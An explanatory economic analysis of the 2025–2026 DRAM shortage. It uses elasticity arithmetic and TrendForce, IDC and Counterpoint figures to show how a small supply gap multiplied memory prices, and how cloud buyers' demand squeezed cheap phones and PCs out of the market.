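By the end of 2026, the contract price of conventional DRAM was about six times its level in the third quarter of 2025, although published estimates put the shortage at only a few per cent of demand. Prices rose this far because few buyers could quickly manage with less memory, and cloud companies had the money to keep buying. Most of the reduction in demand came from cheap phones and PCs, which manufacturers stopped making or priced beyond the reach of many customers.

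### How a few per cent can multiply a price

The effect of a shortage on price depends on the price elasticity of demand, *e*, which measures how strongly buyers respond when the price changes. At an elasticity of 0.1, a 10% price rise leads them to cut their purchases by about 1%. If the elasticity is the same at every price, the quantity that buyers want is proportional to the price raised to the power −*e*. When supply falls short by a fraction *s* of what they want at the old price, the price has to rise until they want only 1 − *s* of it:

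Price factor = (1 − *s*)^(−1/*e*)

| Shortfall | Elasticity of 0.5 | Elasticity of 0.1 | Elasticity of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.04 | 1.22 | 1.50 |
| 5% | 1.11 | 1.67 | 2.79 |
| 10% | 1.23 | 2.87 | 8.23 |

The 5% row is close to GF Securities' estimate of a 4% shortfall, which Mochizuki thought was probably too low. A 5% shortfall raises the price by 11% if buyers are fairly flexible and almost triples it if they are very inflexible.

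Device makers are inflexible in the short run partly because a phone designed for 8 GB needs 8 GB, and a new design takes months. Memory has also been a small part of what a device costs, so even a large increase in its price changed the price of the device only a little. For a product that needs a fixed amount of memory:

Elasticity of demand for memory ≈ memory's share of the product's price × elasticity of demand for the product

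If memory makes up 10% of a phone's price and phone sales fall by 1.5% for every 1% rise in phone prices, the elasticity of demand for memory is 0.15. If memory's share grows to 30%, the elasticity triples to 0.45, so buyers become more sensitive to the price of memory as it rises.

Memory was no longer a minor part of the cost of a data centre in 2026, although people often give that as the reason AI companies tolerated high prices. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash memory together make up 47% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and will make up 68% in 2027. It expects their total capital spending to rise by 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027. On these figures, their spending on everything except memory would fall by about 9% in 2027, which would be odd during a construction boom. TrendForce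 has since lowered its forecast of memory sales for that year, so the 68% may be too high.

A better explanation for the big cloud companies' tolerance of high prices is that a data centre can't earn anything without memory, and none of them wants to open its data centres later than its rivals. Their budgets also nearly doubled in a year, so some of what looks like indifference to price is just growth in demand. TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026) for 8 April describes the largest cloud companies as buying aggressively with "high price tolerance".

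When one group of buyers won't cut back, the others have to cut back more. Suppose data centres take half of all DRAM, roughly the share Micron expected for 2026, and insist on their full amount. A 5% shortage then leaves everyone else with 10% less. If the other buyers' elasticity of demand is 0.1, the price has to rise to 2.9 times its original level to reduce their demand by that much. If their elasticity rises to 0.2 once they have had time to redesign their products, 1.7 times the original price is enough.

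The formula shows how a small shortage could double the price, but a 4% gap can't plausibly explain the whole increase of 2025 and 2026. For a 4% gap to raise prices fivefold, the elasticity would have to be about 0.025, meaning buyers would cut their purchases by less than 2% if the price doubled. More likely, the gap would have been much larger if prices had stayed at their mid-2025 level. At an elasticity of 0.1, a fivefold rise corresponds to a gap of 15%. High prices had already put some buyers off by the time Mochizuki cited the 4%, so the estimate probably covers only the remaining demand.

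The formula also assumes a single price, although buyers paid very different prices for the same memory depending on their contracts. It leaves out early buying, which for a time makes demand rise along with the price. And it assumes that anyone willing to pay can get memory. In February, Cristiano Amon, chief executive of the phone processor maker Qualcomm, said otherwise: "That issue is not just the price. The issue is just availability" (China Daily, 2026). He expected the memory supply to determine how many phones the industry could sell.

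### Contract prices by quarter

The table below chains together TrendForce's estimates of the quarterly change in conventional DRAM contract prices. The figure for the fourth quarter of 2025 comes from Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026), and the figure for the first quarter of 2026 comes from DRAMeXchange's *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026). The later figures are forecasts. Those for the second and third quarters of 2026 come from DRAMeXchange's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026) and TechNews' *3Q26 記憶體價格持續受 AI server 需求支撐，惟因消費端壓力擴大、高基期影響，漲幅收斂* (2026), and the rest come from EconoTimes.

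| Quarter | Change from previous quarter | Price as a multiple of Q3 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | +45–50% | 1.5 |
| Q1 2026 | +93–98% | 2.8–3.0 |
| Q2 2026 (forecast) | +58–63% | 4.4–4.8 |
| Q3 2026 (forecast) | +13–18% | 5.0–5.7 |
| Q4 2026 (forecast) | +10–15% | 5.5–6.6 |
| Q1 2027 (forecast) | +5–10% | 5.8–7.2 |
| Q2 2027 (forecast) | +3–8% | 5.9–7.8 |
| Q3 2027 (forecast) | 0–5% | 5.9–8.2 |
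| Q4 2027 (forecast) | 0–5% | 5.9–8.6 |

TrendForce underestimated how much conventional DRAM contract prices would rise in the first quarter of 2026. In January it forecast an increase of 55–60%, according to StorageNewsletter's *Memory Makers Prioritize Server Applications, Driving Across-the-Board Price Increases in 1Q26*. Within about a month it raised the forecast to 90–95%, which was still slightly low.

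The contract price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 by September 2026, according to Fortune figures that TechRadar cites. This 5.5-fold increase supports the chained figures.

Counterpoint found that DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, or 4.7 times as much. TrendForce's totals of $41.4 billion and $192.6 billion give an increase of 365%. If the makers shipped 15% to 20% more memory than a year before, the average price per gigabit roughly quadrupled. That is a smaller rise than in conventional contract prices, because the average includes HBM, most of which makers sold at prices fixed a year ahead, and conventional memory sold under older agreements. HBM's share of DRAM revenue fell.

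These revenues also show what the shortage cost buyers, who paid about $150 billion more in one quarter than a year earlier for perhaps a sixth more memory.

Price increases slowed sharply from the summer. In July, TrendForce attributed this to weaker consumer demand than it had expected and to already very high prices, TechNews reported. By December, according to 박, long-term agreements had capped the price of about half of all purchases, and PC and phone makers could hardly pay more.

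TrendForce's forecasts for 2027 add up to a further price rise of 8% to 31% over the year. Counterpoint expects smaller increases in the first quarter and stable prices from about the middle of the year. At the midpoints of the table, the average price in 2027 is still about 45% higher than in 2026, because buyers made many of their 2026 purchases at the lower prices of the first half. 凤凰网's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平* (2026) reports a TrendForce forecast that DRAM revenue will grow by 69% to $1.15 trillion. Such prices would produce about that much revenue if 16% more memory were sold.

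### Spot prices

Spot prices stopped rising long before contract prices did. TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026) for 4 February describes spot prices as high but flat, in a quarter when contract prices almost doubled. TweakTown's *DRAM prices to increase by up to 63% in Q2* noted that DDR5 got cheaper in the United States and China around the end of March. By May, buyers who needed stock for urgent orders were bidding DDR5 up again, while DDR4 trade stayed slow, according to Electronics Media's *[Insights] Memory Spot Price Update*.

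On 27 November, an 8-gigabit DDR4 chip cost $42.71 on the spot market and a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip $60.33, both down about 1% from the previous session, 권 reported. These small falls probably did not mean the shortage was over. The DDR4 chip still cost 55% more than its October contract price of $27.50, and the DDR5 chip about a quarter more than its September contract price. While spot prices are this far above contract prices, makers have little reason to offer cheaper contracts.

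*A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the October DDR4 price was the nineteenth monthly record in a row. DDR4 also cost more per gigabit than DDR5 under contract, at $3.44 compared with $3.00, though the two prices are a month apart. The difference was 15%, compared with 42% on the spot market.

### Who got memory first

Memory makers served cloud companies first. According to an analysis carried by DRAMeXchange, the makers had almost no stock by June and were giving most of their additional supply to high-capacity modules for AI servers, which left less for PC and phone makers. Even after negotiating long-term agreements, North American cloud companies ordered more server modules in the third quarter, and 박 attributes that quarter's increase in conventional DRAM prices to these extra orders.

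Large device makers came next in line for memory, but TrendForce reported in February that even the biggest PC makers, which had guaranteed allocations, were running down their stocks. American phone brands settled most of their first-quarter contracts from late 2025 onwards, while Chinese brands were still negotiating in February. IDC (2026) expected Samsung's secure memory supply to help its phone business gain market share while total Android sales fell by a fifth. Apple was close to a multi-year DRAM agreement with Samsung in November, according to a Korean newspaper report relayed by EconoTimes.

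Smaller phone brands had more trouble getting memory. TrendForce warned in April that their supply was already constrained and that memory makers might reduce allocations further in the second half of the year.

Module makers and the buyers without contracts they supply, such as shops and small PC builders, were among the last to get memory. In the spring, memory makers cut shipments to module makers and PC makers at the same time. A PC maker that received only part of its allocation then had to buy the rest at a higher price, either from the memory makers or from module makers, which were short themselves. In *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027*, Han (2026) expected the imbalance to worsen in 2027 as more supply went into long-term agreements.

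PC memory prices kept rising in early 2026 despite weaker PC sales. TrendForce had lowered its forecast of PC demand, but prices still rose because memory makers also reduced supply to PC companies.

Makers of inexpensive, high-volume electronics were least able to pay the higher prices. By March, the memory in some of their products cost more than the products sold for, according to DRAMeXchange. Many of these products use old types of DRAM that the three big companies were abandoning, so their makers turned to Taiwanese suppliers. The largest of these, Nanya, had revenue of $627 million in the third quarter of 2025 and $4.18 billion a year later.

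### Micron's consumer business

Micron withdrew further from the consumer market than its rivals did. In 2025 it decided to close Crucial, the brand it had used to sell memory modules to consumers for three decades. Kelt Reeves, whose company Falcon Northwest builds expensive custom PCs, told Bloomberg that the announcement set off a rush for stock that pushed prices to new highs in January. Falcon Northwest's average PC had already risen by $1,500 in 2025, to about $8,000.

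Micron's closure of its Crucial brand didn't reduce the world's supply of memory, because the chips it would have sold as Crucial modules could go to its other customers. But people upgrading their PCs had one fewer supplier with its own chip factories, and had to rely more on module firms with no guaranteed supply.

Micron still sells memory to phone and PC makers, at a very high profit. In the quarter to early September 2026, its Mobile and Client unit had an operating margin (the share of revenue left after running costs) of 88%, up from 29% a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware. The margin at Cloud Memory, which serves the largest data-centre customers, rose from 48% to 76%. Mobile and Client was nevertheless the only unit that shipped less memory that quarter.

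PC makers were apparently paying more for memory than AI companies, which seems to conflict with the common view that AI companies get memory first because they pay the most. In September, the contract price of a PC's DDR5 chip was $3.00 per gigabit, well above Counterpoint's average of $1.90 for all DRAM sold in the quarter. If price alone decided who got memory, Micron should have moved chips from cloud customers to PC makers.

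Cloud companies offered very large orders and commitments for several years, and Micron had to deliver what it had already promised them. Micron might also have struggled to sell many more chips to phone and PC makers without cutting prices, because these companies were selling far fewer devices. The fall in Micron's client shipments may therefore be due as much to customers who gave up on buying as to customers Micron turned away.

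The shortage helped Samsung's chip business but hurt its phone business. TechRadar reported that in the third quarter the company made a record operating profit of 107.4 trillion won (about $80 billion), almost entirely from chips, while its phone and network division lost money.

### Fewer phones, and fewer cheap ones

Phone makers shipped 255.3 million phones in the third quarter of 2026, 22% fewer than a year before. That was the largest fall on record, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026).

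Gangwar's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (2026) and 凤凰网's *14年来首次！2027年全球手机出货量跌破10亿部* (2026) summarize the new annual forecasts that IDC published at the start of December. The 2025 PC figure and the first two average prices in the table are calculated from IDC's percentage changes.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones shipped | 1.27 billion | 1.09 billion | 953 million |
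| Average phone price | $455 | $585 | $682 |
| Phones under $200 | 533 million | | about 180 million |
| PCs shipped | 296 million | 255 million | 227 million |

People would then spend about 13% more on phones in 2027 than in 2025 and get a quarter fewer.

The number of phones under $200 falls by about 350 million between 2025 and 2027. This is more than the total decline of 314 million, so the number above $200 rises slightly. Some of those are models that used to sell for less than $200.

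The loss of cheap phones also means that the average price doesn't show how much the price of any one phone changed. Suppose that phones under $200 cost $130 on average in 2025. If no price had changed, selling so few of them would still have raised the average from $455 to about $585, more than half of the increase to $682. This estimate overstates the effect, because some models left the group when their prices rose above $200. IDC expects every major brand to raise its prices by 10% to 30%.

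Cheap phones suffer most because memory is a larger part of their cost. Counterpoint estimated in February that DRAM could soon make up as much as 30% of the cost of parts in a low-end phone, compared with 10% in early 2025. A rough calculation gives a similar picture for the autumn. At $1.90 per gigabit, the 4 GB in a basic phone costs about $61 and the 12 GB in a premium phone about $182. At a quarter of that price, roughly the level a year earlier, they would have cost $15 and $46. The basic phone's memory has gone up by only a third as much in dollars, but $46 is almost a third of the price of a $150 phone, and $137 is less than a seventh of the price of a $1,000 phone. (Phone memory sells under its own contracts, so actual costs differ.)

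At those prices a phone maker can't build a phone to sell for under $100, because less than $40 would be left for the screen, battery, processor, assembly and the retailer's share. In February, IDC analysts Popal and Jeronimo (2026) had already called this market of about 171 million phones "permanently uneconomical". They did not expect memory prices to return to their old level.

Phone shipments are forecast to fall more in regions where phones are cheaper. In February, IDC forecast a 20.6% fall for the Middle East and Africa in 2026. In May, it forecast a fall of only 6.3% for North America, where 60% of phones cost more than $800. The shortage has hardly affected Apple. IDC expects iPhone shipments to fall by 2.8% in 2027, compared with 15.8% for Android phones.

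Manufacturers have also changed the phones they sell. *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Keep Rising and Squeeze Smartphone Builds* (2026) reports that TrendForce expected 12 GB of memory to become usual in expensive phones and 8 GB in mid-range ones, with 4 GB still common in the cheapest. Yet average memory per phone was still rising, to 8.5 GB in 2026, because phones with little memory were disappearing. Counterpoint found manufacturers withdrawing low-margin models and concentrating on fewer products, according to Prokerala's *Global smartphone shipments projected to fall 14 pc in 2026* (2026).

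IDC and Counterpoint forecast similar falls in smartphone shipments for 2026, of 14.0% and 13.9%, but they disagree on 2027. IDC expects another 12.6% fall and Counterpoint only 6%, a difference of about 70 million phones. IDC has also revised its own forecasts considerably. In February it expected a small recovery in 2027. *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026), published in August, was too pessimistic about 2026. IDC has since added about 35 million phones to its forecast for that year and taken 72 million from 2027. It now expects no growth until 2028, when it thinks memory supply will begin to improve in the second half.

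### PCs, consoles and cars

IDC's forecast for PCs is almost as bad as the one for phones. IDC expects shipments to fall by 13.9% in 2026 and 11.2% in 2027, to the lowest annual total since 2005, and PC prices to rise by 15.7% in 2027. *Think PC prices are bad now?* (Hunt, 2026) describes how the cheapest PCs, like the cheapest phones, are disappearing first.

By the end of 2026, shops had not yet passed on the full cost of memory. IDC noted holiday offers of laptops with 16 GB of memory for under $500. The eight 16-gigabit DDR5 chips needed for 16 GB together cost about $70 under contract in October 2025 and $384 in September 2026. Laptop makers could not have paid the September price and sold at $500 for a profit, so they must have bought the memory earlier or on better terms. IDC advised shoppers that the 2026 holiday season may be the last chance to find a mainstream laptop at a budget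 price.

The evidence for consoles and cars is mostly about plans and worries rather than lost sales. In February, Mochizuki reported that Sony was considering delaying its next PlayStation to 2028 or 2029 and that Nintendo was thinking of raising the price of the Switch 2. Consoles are especially exposed to rising memory prices because their makers design them years ahead with a fixed amount of memory and sell them at a low price to attract players. Graphics DRAM was also short because memory makers gave it little capacity.

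Carmakers, unlike makers of cheap phones, can afford to pay several times the old price for memory because it is a very small part of the price of a car. A missing chip can stop them from finishing a vehicle worth tens of thousands of dollars, so panic buying is a reasonable response. Micron's Automotive and Embedded unit, which also serves industrial customers, raised its operating margin from 20% to 79% in a year, so its customers evidently paid the higher prices.

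### Memory freed by lost sales

Every phone or PC that a manufacturer does not build leaves memory for other buyers. Phone makers will ship about 178 million fewer phones in 2026 than in 2025, and most of the drop is in cheap models. At 4 GB each, the 178 million phones would have used 0.7 exabytes of DRAM. At the average of 8.5 GB, they would have used 1.5 exabytes, or 3% of the roughly 50 exabytes that the industry sells in a year. The drop of 41 million PCs frees about another 0.7 exabytes, if each would have had 16 GB.

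The total is 1.4 to 2.2 exabytes, or about 3% to 4% of the year's DRAM. That is close to GF Securities' estimate of the entire gap in early 2026, and it helps explain why TrendForce's later estimate was only 1% to 2%.

If phone and PC makers had kept buying as before, the price would have had to rise until other customers cut their purchases by the same amount. At an elasticity of 0.1, reducing demand by another 3% to 4% takes a price rise of about 35% to 50%. This is only a rough guide to how much the lost sales held prices down, but the effect is large and the timing is consistent with it. In the third quarter, phone shipments fell by 22%, which freed between 2% and 5% of that quarter's DRAM, and TrendForce's forecast of the price rise dropped from around 60% to around 15%.

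Phone makers' behaviour also gives some idea of real elasticities. TrendForce expected phone memory prices to rise by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026, and TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Continue Rising in 2Q26, Pressuring Smartphone Production* (2026) forecast a further rise of at least 70% to 75% for the older LPDDR4X in the second. Together, these increases would make prices about 3.2 times as high in six months. If they caused the whole 22% fall in phone shipments, the elasticity was about 0.2. The true figure is probably lower, because each phone held more memory on average and some makers could not get enough memory at any price. Even so, phone makers responded far more than the market as a whole seems to have, as one would expect if cloud companies barely cut back.

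The freed memory does not reach other buyers immediately. A memory maker can't put the LPDDR4X from a cheap phone into a server, so it has to start different wafers and wait for them to be finished. Phone brands had also promised to buy set volumes under long-term agreements, and TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Price 2Q26* explains that they were finding it hard to use that much.

Lost phone and PC sales slowed the rise in memory prices but did not reverse it, because server buyers bought the memory that phone and PC makers did not. If cloud companies keep buying it, phones will not get cheaper until new memory factories start production, and IDC expects the first output from those factories to go to AI and servers too.
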